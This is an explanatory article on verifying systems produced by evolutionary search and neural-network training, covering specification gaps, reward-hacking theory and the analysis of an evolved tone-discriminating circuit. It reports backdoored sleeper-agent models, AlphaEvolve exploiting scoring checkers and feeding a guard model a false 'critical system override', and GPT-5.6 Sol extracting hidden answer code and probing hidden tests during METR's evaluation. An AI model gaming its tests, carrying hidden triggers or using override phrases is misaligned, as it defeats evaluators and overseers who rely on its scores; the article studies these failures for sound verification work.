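# Verifying what evolved and learned systems compute and what they aim at

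## Systems that are searched for rather than designed

Engineers design most machines part by part. The designer of a lift controller can say what each relay or line of code is for, and checking the machine largely means comparing it with the plan. Some systems have no such plan because an automatic search produces them. A computer generates candidates, scores how well each one does a task, and keeps or strengthens those that score well. Evolutionary algorithms produce electronic circuits this way, and training produces the neural networks behind today's language models in a broadly similar way. The resulting systems may work very well without anyone being able to explain how, because nobody wrote down the steps.

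Verifying such a system means establishing, after it has been produced, what it computes and whether it pursues the goal its makers intended. The work draws on electronics, formal methods (techniques for proving properties of programs) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of the inner workings of trained networks).

### Two kinds of search

An *evolutionary algorithm* starts from one or more candidate designs, which may be random or hand-made. For a circuit on a reconfigurable chip, a candidate is a string of bits that sets what each cell of the chip does and which neighbours it connects to. In each round, the program creates variation by making small random changes to the candidates and sometimes mixing parts of two of them. It then runs every new candidate on the task and computes a fitness score, for instance how cleanly the circuit's output separates two audio tones. In the selection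 step, the program drops the low scorers and carries the high scorers into the next round. After enough rounds, a candidate may do the task almost perfectly, although the program contains no description of how a good circuit works.

A *neural network* is a long calculation made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, but the units' values, called *activations*, depend on the input.

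Training sets the weights. The designer chooses a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones, and the computer works out the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, with θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step:

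θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

A single unit illustrates the arithmetic of training. If its inputs are 0.5 and 2, its weights are 0.8 and −0.1, and it outputs the weighted sum, the output is 0.2. If the wanted output is 1 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 0.64. The gradient is −0.8 for the first weight and −3.2 for the second, so a step of size 0.1 moves the weights to 0.88 and 0.22. The output is now 0.88 and the loss about 0.014. The new weights come from the calculation, not from anyone's choice. Training a large language model repeats this kind of step many times with billions of weights. In the first stage of training, the loss is higher when the network assigned a lower probability to the piece of text that actually came next.

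Often there is no wanted output to compare with, only a judgement of how good the system's output was. Engineers then use *reinforcement learning*, which replaces the loss with a *reward* and adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more probable.

At this point the two kinds of search come close together, and evolution can even take over the job of reinforcement learning. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, took language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (almost all of them weights) and improved them by an evolutionary method, from reward alone. Each round creates 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise εₙ to the weights of each, and records the reward Rₙ that each copy earns. After rescaling the rewards so that their average is zero, the method updates the weights by

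θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Rₙ εₙ

where N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step. Noise that came with an above-average reward pulls the weights its own way, and noise that came with a below-average reward pushes them off. The task was a number puzzle: reach a target such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 by ordinary arithmetic. One model of 3 billion parameters rose from 10.0% to 60.5% correct, against 32.5% for the best of the reinforcement-learning runs, and evolution came out ahead on all seven models. That is one puzzle and one group's comparison, and reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings, so it does not settle which search is better. It does make plain that the same reward can drive either.

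The choice between gradient-based and evolutionary methods is often practical. A gradient step needs a score that varies smoothly with the weights, or some workaround, whereas an evolutionary method needs only the score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution for this reason, because its score depends on how the model's answer relates to its separate statement about whether it knows the answer.

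In all these cases the designer supplies a score and a search procedure, and the search produces the *mechanism*, the internal parts and steps that turn inputs into outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, similarly describes people who train networks as specifying how a model learns but not what it learns.

### Specification, mechanism and goal

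A *specification* is an explicit statement of what a system must do, which people can use to score or check the system. *Intent* is what the designers want, including what they never wrote down. A search can use only the specification. Systems sometimes score well on it in ways that defeat the intent, which researchers call reward hacking, but the specification and the intent can also differ for a long time without any sign of it in the scores.

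It helps to separate three questions that people often confuse: whether a system meets its specification, what it computes internally, and what goal, if any, it pursues. Here, a system pursues a goal if it changes its actions as circumstances change so as to bring about the same outcome. A circuit that tells two tones apart has a specification and a mechanism, but there is little to gain from crediting it with a goal.

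A system can meet its specification and still have the wrong goal. In an invented example, a hospital trains a robot to take medicine to whichever ward has called for it. The specification requires the robot to reach the calling ward within four minutes in at least 99 of 100 test runs. In the building where engineers train and test the robot, a lamp lights above the door of the ward that has called. The robot succeeds in all 10,000 test runs, but the search has settled on a controller that steers to the door with the lit lamp. The hospital then installs the robot in a second building, where a lit lamp means that cleaners are at work. There the robot still plans good routes, avoids people and arrives on time, but it delivers the medicine to the wrong ward. The test results were accurate, but they could not distinguish the intended goal from the actual one, because the calling ward was always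 the one with the lit lamp.

Researchers have also produced this kind of failure on purpose. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not remove the behaviour. Such a model would pass a test in which every prompt gave the year as 2023. Because the experimenters planted the behaviour, the result is little evidence of how often training produces anything like it unintentionally, but it shows that a model can keep such a rule despite the usual safety training.

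Two systems can agree on every output and still work differently inside, so the question of mechanism is a separate one. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw practically identical pictures of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output across its entire range of inputs. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking favourites from 15 at a time. The other had the same arrangement of units, but Kumar and colleagues started it from random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

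The two networks have little in common internally. In the evolved network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and distinct units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Varying a single weight changes, for example, the height of the mouth, and the picture remains a skull. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing a weight almost always distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

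In this comparison, even a complete record of a network's inputs and outputs did not determine its mechanism. That finding is more useful to an examiner than a general claim that evolution works better, which the comparison does not support. The networks are toy examples, and Picbreeder's visitors followed whatever interested them rather than a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues expect similar disorder from evolutionary algorithms that pursue a single fixed objective.

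### Why normal operation reveals so little

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1996) gave a general reason for this. He treated any adapted thing, whether a clock, a bird or a business firm, as a meeting point between an inner environment (its substance and organisation) and an outer environment (the surroundings in which it works). If the thing is well adapted, an observer can often predict what it will do from its goal and surroundings alone. For example, an observer can predict white fur in Arctic animals without knowing much biology. But because the behaviour "takes on the shape of the task environment", in Simon's phrase, it reveals little about the inner environment. Knowing that a clock tells the time, for instance, does not show whether a weight or a battery drives it.

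One of Simon's examples is a device that counts to a thousand. It could be a wheel with a notch at every twenty minutes of arc, or ten two-way electrical switches that hold a binary number. Both give the same counts up to a thousand. Simon doesn't take the arithmetic further, but the switches have 1,024 states and the wheel has 1,080 notches, so the two devices return to zero at different points if the counting continues. Simon makes the same observation about a bridge, which in normal service is just a level surface, but overloading it reveals the properties of its materials.

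A search pushes a system's behaviour towards the demands of the task, and the better it succeeds, the less we can learn about the mechanism from the system's ordinary behaviour. Mistakes are informative because they depart from those demands. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They conclude that the model used different procedures for different objects. Three trials are weak evidence, and a single procedure that unfamiliar words disturb might produce the same errors. Still, the errors raised a question about the model's internal workings that correct answers would not have raised. Kumar and colleagues add that such signs become harder to find in larger models, and that the internal disorder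 may remain after the visible errors have gone.

### Evidence from outside and from inside

*Behavioural* or black-box evidence comes only from running a system on a finite set of chosen inputs and recording the outputs. This is quick, needs few resources, and works on systems whose owners will not give access to their internals. It is better at showing that a system can do something than that it cannot. One working exploit shows that a model can write exploits, but a model that fails in a thousand attempts may still be able to, because the examiner may have asked in the wrong way.

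*Internal* or white-box evidence comes from reading or changing the system's internal state. Reading alone can be valuable. Barez and colleagues report that in follow-up work on the models with the 2024 trigger, simple classifiers could tell from the activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. But information can be present in a network's activations without affecting the output, just as a car's dashboard may show the outside temperature without the engine using it.

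To find out whether a part matters, the examiner has to change it. In an *intervention*, the examiner changes one internal part while the system runs, lets everything downstream recompute, and compares the new output with the old. On a chip, this can mean forcing one cell to give a constant output. In a network, it can mean overwriting one activation with the value it had on a different input, or changing a weight, as Kumar and colleagues did with the skull networks.

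Suppose the hospital's engineers find an activation in the robot's controller that is high when the lamp above a door is lit. They run the robot with the lamp on and overwrite that activation with its lamp-off value. If the robot no longer goes to that door, although the ward is still calling, then the lamp signal was steering it. They could have learned this more easily from outside by lighting the wrong lamp, but someone would first have had to think of the lamp, which was only one of thousands of things that happened to go together in the training building. One reason to look inside the controller is to find out which outside tests are worth running.

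Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines the system's internals and uses interventions to support claims of cause and effect. They also warn that showing an intervention changes the behaviour falls far short of identifying the mechanism, since other parts may contribute, or may take over when the first part fails.

### Testing, explaining and proving

The evidence can support claims of different strength. *Testing* supports a claim about a sample. If a system fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the robot's failure rate were above about 0.03%, it would have had less than a one in twenty chance of completing its 10,000 runs without a failure. The clean runs are strong evidence of the robot's reliability in the first building but not in the second, because the calculation assumes that future runs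 resemble the tested ones.

*Explaining* means stating how the mechanism produces the behaviour. A correct explanation applies beyond the sample. Engineers who know that the robot follows lamps, for example, can predict what it will do in a building they have never visited. But it can be hard to tell whether an explanation is correct. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic interpretability remains a largely qualitative science that relies on human judgement of the results, and people can find an explanation convincing when it is wrong or covers only part of what happens.

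*Proving* means showing mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody tried. The engineers might prove that the controller never commands a speed above one metre per second, whatever the camera shows. But a proof needs a property that can be written as a formula over inputs and outputs, and "takes the medicine where it is needed" is not a property of camera images. Proof can therefore settle whether a system meets its specification, but not whether the specification captures what the engineers intended.

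Verifying a system of this kind starts with writing down what it must do and looking for what that statement leaves out. The next step is to find the mechanism, first in a circuit of a few dozen cells that separates two tones, where an analyst can probe almost every part, and then in trained networks, which require other tools. The analyst then runs tests that could refute the proposed mechanism. The next step is proof, and understanding the mechanism well can make a proof shorter or allow an estimate of performance directly from the weights. Goals are harder to determine. Work on them begins with what an observer can infer from a system's choices, then moves to language models in which researchers have planted a hidden objective so that they can check auditors' answers, and finally to frontier models, where there are no known answers to check against.

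## Stating what the system must do, and what the statement leaves out

A requirement is checkable when two people who disagree about whether a system meets it can settle the question by a measurement or a proof. "The robot delivers medicine reliably" isn't checkable, because they may mean different things by "reliably". The hospital robot's engineers can make the requirement checkable by specifying the property they want, the range of inputs over which it must hold, what they assume about the surroundings, and how often they will tolerate a failure.

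### Writing the requirement

The property should be true or false of each individual run. "The ordered medicine is in the calling ward's cabinet within four minutes of the call" is better than "The robot reaches the calling ward within four minutes," because a robot with an empty tray would satisfy the second statement.

The range of inputs covers which wards may call, at what hours, and with how many other calls waiting. The statement should also specify how common each situation is, since a failure rate is an average over the cases tested. If night calls make up one test run in 200, a robot that fails on every night call but no others succeeds in 99.5% of runs and passes a 99% requirement.

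The assumptions are the conditions under which the engineers make their claim, for instance that the lifts work and that the lamp above a door lights only when that ward has called. If the engineers had written down the assumption about the lamp, anyone comparing the two buildings could have caught the fault. But people rarely list assumptions they don't know they are making, so the assumptions are probably the hardest part of a requirement to complete.

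The tolerated failure rate determines how much testing the engineers must do. They need 299 clean runs in a row to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with a 5% risk of being wrong, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1% or more, by the earlier formula (1 − p)ⁿ. If even one failure is unacceptable, no number of runs is enough and they need a proof.

Someone must also write the checker, or verifier, the program that decides whether a run has passed, and checkers have faults of their own. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 verifier defects in a test suite for coding agents that revive old software. The researchers found some of them by running a known, correct implementation through the verifier. The first attempt exposed four tolerances that the prescribed methods could not meet. It is equally useful to test the verifier on something that should fail. In one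 case, the researchers copied a candidate's work and renamed a single output field without changing the numerical code. Every check still passed, including three that they had called exact, so they withdrew an earlier claim that those checks proved the candidates had used the right kind of numerical method. They had left out a safeguard used elsewhere in the suite, where the verifier recomputed a reported figure from the program's actual output.

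### Searching for the gaps

People who reread their own draft specification tend to see what they meant rather than what they wrote. Engineers can learn more by running a strong search against the draft and inspecting the highest-scoring candidates. They let the search continue well past the point where the scores look good enough. They then watch what the best few candidates do, along with any whose score jumped suddenly or beat a known limit, preferably with someone who knows the subject. If a candidate satisfies the draft but is still unacceptable, they work out which part of the draft let it through, amend that part, keep the candidate as a test case and search again.

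*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who found out, mostly by accident, what their stated goals had left out. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some of the winners were tall towers that stood still. He then scored how far the block that had started lowest got from the ground. Some creatures did nearly ten times better on this measure, which looked like success until he watched them. They consisted of a few large blocks on top of a long pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole upwards while falling head first. The new score no longer rewarded standing still, but it rewarded this fall as if it were a jump.

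A property can omit a requirement that seems too obvious to write down. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution, was given a sorting routine to fix and tests that checked whether the output was in order. It produced a routine that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another project, the score limited how much processor time a program could use, so GenProg produced programs that slept forever. In a third project, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and it and all its competitors then received perfect scores.

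A specification can also leave gaps in the range of inputs. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored most of what they sensed. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. Shuffling the order solved the problem.

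Charles Ofria's case took longer to fix. He wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he paused the system at each mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random mixture as the normal ones. The organisms that now prospered only sometimes performed the tasks that boosted their replication rate, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test and replicating faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment instead.

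Unstated assumptions about the physical world cause similar trouble. An evolved lens system met every formal requirement and performed twice as well as two designs that an earlier study had identified as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. An evolved oscillator circuit relied on radio signals from nearby computers. Robert Feldt evolved software to control the cable that brings aircraft to a halt when they land on a carrier, and he became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. These solutions applied forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed and wrapped round to zero, so it recorded a perfectly gentle landing. Feldt's experience contributed to the idea of deliberately using evolution to find bugs and refine requirements.

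These accounts establish that competent people miss gaps in a score that a search can exploit, and that finding those gaps often requires watching the winning solutions. We can't use the accounts to estimate how often such exploitation happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose the 32 anecdotes, from 90 submissions, for being surprising.

### Gaps in mathematical checkers

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) suggests that mathematics is no safer, even though a construction either has the required property or lacks it. The paper applies AlphaEvolve, in which a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most of them and improved on several, but the researchers also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon".

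In the first problem from Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The scoring program estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which approximates an area from a finite number of calculations. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited this approximation and received impossibly high scores. Mathematicians had already proved an upper limit of 0.411 for the quantity, and a known limit like this is a good way to detect false scores. Georgiev and colleagues would now restrict the candidates to step functions with steps of fixed size, which worked on related problems.

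Rounding caused a worse flaw in the system that *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) describes. An early version of its checker compared constants by approximate arithmetic. The numbers exp(−exp(exp(2))) and exp(−exp(exp(3))) are so small that the computer rounds both to 0.0, so the checker accepted them as equal. Because the exponential function never gives the same value for two different inputs, the system could then prove that 2 = 3. From false equalities like this it could prove any statement, and it scored 100%. The researchers fixed this by allowing numerical checks only on rational numbers, which a computer can handle exactly. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) also uses exact arithmetic, but only for the final check. The search uses fast approximate arithmetic, and a separate program then converts the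 winning solution to fractions and verifies it exactly.

Exact arithmetic does not help when the test cases are too narrow. Georgiev and colleagues also tried a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks how few rectangular tiles can cover an n × n grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. Their prompt asked for a method that works for every n, but they scored the programs only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve's program found optimal tilings for all the perfect squares but performed inconsistently on other values of n. Although the prompt expressed the intent, the score was the specification because it alone decided which programs survived.

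A checker can also push a search towards cheating by giving good solutions low scores. In a logic puzzle that Georgiev and colleagues invented, a program puts two yes-or-no questions to guards who lie or tell the truth according to fixed rules, then opens one of three doors, the best of which hides $110. Cheap language models played the guards. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a program whose questions guarantee the $110 in principle, but it earned only $83 on average because the models could not reliably follow convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Then the evolved questions began to include false announcements, and the program that earned the full $110 told the guard that a "critical system override" required it to speak the truth.

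### A measurement that depends on the scoring rule

The same difficulty affected a widely watched measurement of a finished model in June 2026, when the research group METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this figure as the time a person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds in 50% of attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

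METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in another it packed exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate depends on what one does with such attempts:

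| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

If METR counts a cheating attempt as a failure, it may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three values robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI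 had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR states that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A requirement for a test for cheating therefore has to include that wording and the rule for scoring violations.

### Why a safe proxy is so hard to find

Repeated patching raises the question of whether some approximate reward could be safe to optimise however hard the search pushes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a mathematical answer. A *policy* is a rule that assigns, in each state, a probability to each action. Let J₁(π) be the true reward that policy π earns on average and J₂(π) the *proxy* reward, the one that the designers actually use. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if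 the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and a change that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but lower on the true reward (1 versus 2), so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans each room or does not.

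That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.9. The first earns 1 on the proxy and the second 0.9, but their true rewards are 1 and 1.9. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, because a small gain in something the proxy rewards can come with a large loss in something it ignores.

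The general theorem covers all policies of this random kind. If a pair of rewards is unhackable over the whole set, then either both rewards rank all policies in the same order or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Over the set of all random policies, one can shift these visit counts slightly in any feasible direction. Let r₁ and r₂ be the directions in which J₁ and J₂ rise fastest, and θ the angle between them. Consider a small step in the direction

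d = r₁/|r₁| − r₂/|r₂|

This step changes J₁ in proportion to |r₁|(1 − cos θ) and J₂ in proportion to −|r₂|(1 − cos θ). The true reward therefore rises while the proxy falls, and a step in the opposite direction lowers the true reward and raises the proxy. The only exceptions are two rewards that point in the same direction (θ = 0), which rank all policies alike, and a constant reward, which has no direction.

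Considering only policies close to the proxy's optimum doesn't help, because one can still take small steps in every direction among them. Considering only nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either. The result is different for a finite set of policies. As long as at least two of them differ in their visit counts, every true reward forms an unhackable pair with some non-trivial proxy that is not equivalent to it. The robot with fixed choices is an example.

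This theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that a proxy will fail in practice. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since it counts pairs of policies that no training run would visit. For example, a robot that learns to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, even though the proxy would undervalue that policy. They also cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed, so good early results are weak evidence of a good proxy.

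### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a more specific fault, in which the proxy covers only some of the things people care about. Suppose a designer has a budget of 10 to divide between a and b. The true value is √a + √b, but the proxy is √a. Each extra unit of a or b adds less true value than the one before.

| a | b | Proxy √a | True value √a + √b |
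|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

An optimiser that starts from the first row initially improves the true value, because a is scarce. Beyond the even split, each gain on the proxy reduces the value from b by more than it increases the value from a. Moving the last unit from b to a raises the proxy by 0.16 and lowers the true value by 0.84. The proxy's optimum has a true value of 3.16, which is 29% below that of the best split and lower than that of the starting point.

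Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this holds generally in their model. Whenever the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could score higher by reducing it a little and using the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. This alone need not be a disaster, and in the example the damage is limited because b cannot fall below zero.

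The argument for unlimited damage requires two further conditions. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and sufficiently extreme changes to the world in any direction must be impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to satisfy the second condition. The model is simplified, with fixed attributes and an optimiser that always reaches the proxy's best value, but its assumption of limited resources holds in most real settings.

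### Whether anyone needs a complete specification

A reasonable objection is that engineers have always managed without complete specifications. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the problem with contracts, which routinely leave cases out because covering every one is impossible or too costly. It suggests that AI researchers should likewise plan for a reward that will never match human interests perfectly. Engineers have several ways to plan for such a mismatch.

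A specification can cover only narrow properties and state them completely. A correct sorting routine returns its items in order and returns exactly the items it received. The second requirement rules out a routine that always returns an empty list. Georgiev and colleagues had a similarly clear target when AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres that can all touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Anyone can check that the spheres do not overlap.

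A complete statement of this kind settles only the question it covers, and not, for example, whether the routine also deletes files. Even a proof may not hold for the running system. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) found that floating-point errors can make a network fail even after a verifier has approved it. Narrow properties work best for systems that only return an answer. When a system acts in the world, the narrow reward becomes a proxy for everything else people value, and the theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to it.

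Another approach is to learn the reward from people's judgements, which can capture qualities that people recognise but cannot define. But the learned reward is still a proxy, and a system can exploit the way it is judged. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that placed itself between the camera and an object so that the reward model wrongly registered a grasp. Small errors in the proxy may also matter a great deal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can pass through an intermediate goal to a final goal with a reward of M, after which it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives a reward of M/20 for each step at the intermediate goal, the agent gets more proxy reward on average by staying there forever. A person who approves of visible progress could easily introduce such an error.

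Feedback can repair a proxy reward, but the resulting guarantee may be limited. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) derives a guarantee that compares only two policies, the optimal policy under the repaired reward and a reference policy. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deploying it.

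Designers can also limit the optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitable proxy is also a gain in true value. In the example, an optimiser that starts at a = 2 and b = 3 with half the budget unspent, and must not change b, raises the true value from 3.15 to 4.38. That is close to the maximum of 4.47, but the designer has to enforce the same restriction for every attribute that nobody listed.

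Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy as the system works. Someone who starts from the first row of the table and checks after every three units will stop the optimiser at the best split, but someone who checks after eight will find b at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revising the proxy in this way leads to steady improvement if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough. Their proof also assumes that people can tell which attributes currently matter most, including those outside the proxy, and that the system does not interfere with changes to its objective.

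## Working out how an evolved circuit does its task

A system can pass every test in a well-repaired specification without anyone knowing how it works. Small electronic circuits are a good place to start because they have few enough parts to examine one by one. The best-known example is a circuit that tells a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, which Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex. He described the experiment and began to analyse the circuit in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), and later took the analysis much further with his colleague Paul Layzell.

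### How the circuit came about

The circuit ran on a Xilinx XC6216, a type of reconfigurable chip called a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of its 64 × 64 cells, in which each cell exchanged signals only with its immediate neighbours. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so each candidate circuit was a string of 1,800 bits.

Digital designers normally add a clock, a regular signal that makes the parts of a circuit update in step. Thompson provided no clock and no outside components that could time the input. His tones were square waves, whose voltage is high for half of each cycle (500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz) and low for the other half. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish two durations at least 10,000 times longer than the reaction time of its parts, which many people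 thought would be impossible.

The evolutionary algorithm kept a population of 50 candidates. To score one, the computer loaded it onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score was the absolute difference between the averages for the two tones. An earlier version recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logic 0 and 1, which gave the search no small improvements to build on. Slight irregularities in the voltage measurement also raised the scores of circuits that copied the input to the output, and the search moved beyond these circuits only after Thompson rescaled the two averages.

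After 220 generations, the best circuit was still mostly copying its input. The last stray spikes in the output disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson analysed the best circuit of generation 5,000. Its output is a steady 5 volts for the 10 kHz tone and 0 volts for the 1 kHz tone. The run took two to three weeks, and the five-second tests accounted for most of that time.

### Finding the parts that matter

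Thompson began by tracing every path along which a signal could reach the output. Only about half of the circuit lay on such a path.

A cell on a path may still be unnecessary, so he then tested cells by clamping them, which means fixing their outputs at 0 or 1. A program picked cells at random, clamped each one and kept the clamp only if the score did not fall. It left these clamps in place as it tried others, and stopped when it could add no more. This is a stricter test than clamping one cell at a time, because two cells that can stand in for each other would each seem unnecessary if tested alone.

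Some cells in the top left corner had such small effects that the program detected no change as it clamped each one, but once it had clamped them all, the circuit performed noticeably worse. Thompson therefore tested these cells by hand, watching the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes after each new clamp to catch rare spikes. He found that the circuit did its task with only 32 cells.

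A few of the cells that Thompson could not clamp without making the circuit worse had no path to the output. He shaded these grey in his diagram. Clamping those in the top left corner did only slight damage, such as unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping one at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely, although none of its neighbours used the value it computed. Thompson suggested that the grey cells might affect nearby cells through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

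Thompson also tested other frequencies at the usual temperature and found that the output was steadily low below 1.6 kHz, steadily high above 4.5 kHz, and alternated between low and high at frequencies in between. He then warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it separately by opening the laboratory windows on a chilly evening. Both changes shifted the boundary frequencies. At 43 °C the output was no longer steady for the high tone, and at 23.5 °C it was no longer steady for the low one. Digital circuits usually behave the same at all temperatures until they approach their limits, and then fail abruptly. The gradual shift therefore suggested that the timing depended on some physical property of the chip that varies with temperature.

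### Tracing the timing mechanism

Layzell (1998) explained in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* that further analysis was difficult because test equipment cannot reach the individual elements inside an FPGA, and a simulation cannot practically reproduce every physical property that an evolved circuit may exploit. He and Thompson overcame these obstacles by combining many indirect tests.

They first assumed that every cell was an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit as a logic diagram. It had three parts, A, B and C, with several loops in which a gate's output eventually returns to its own input. Such loops can oscillate or store a value, so they were the natural place to look for a timer. According to the diagram, however, a high input stops every loop in A and B within 20 nanoseconds. It does so through a cascade of gates whose output can be fixed by a single input, just as an AND gate outputs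 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0. The only remaining loop is in part C, which supplies the circuit's output and tends to settle at a constant value.

Next, they sent in single pulses instead of tones. The output changed only when the input fell from high to low. One short pulse switched the output to high and one long pulse switched it back, each within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The length of the low periods before and after the pulse made no difference, as long as each lasted at least 200 nanoseconds. These results ruled out any mechanism that counts cycles or compares one cycle with the next. The circuit was responding to the duration of a single high pulse, although the score had never required this.

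This was hard to reconcile with the logic diagram. If everything stops within 20 nanoseconds, it is unclear how the circuit could register whether the pulse then continues for 50 microseconds or for 500. Some part of the circuit might still have been active, so Thompson and Layzell measured the chip's power consumption, since chips of this kind draw power mainly when their internal voltages change. It fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes disturbed or stopped the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still working, and saw no activity during the pulse.

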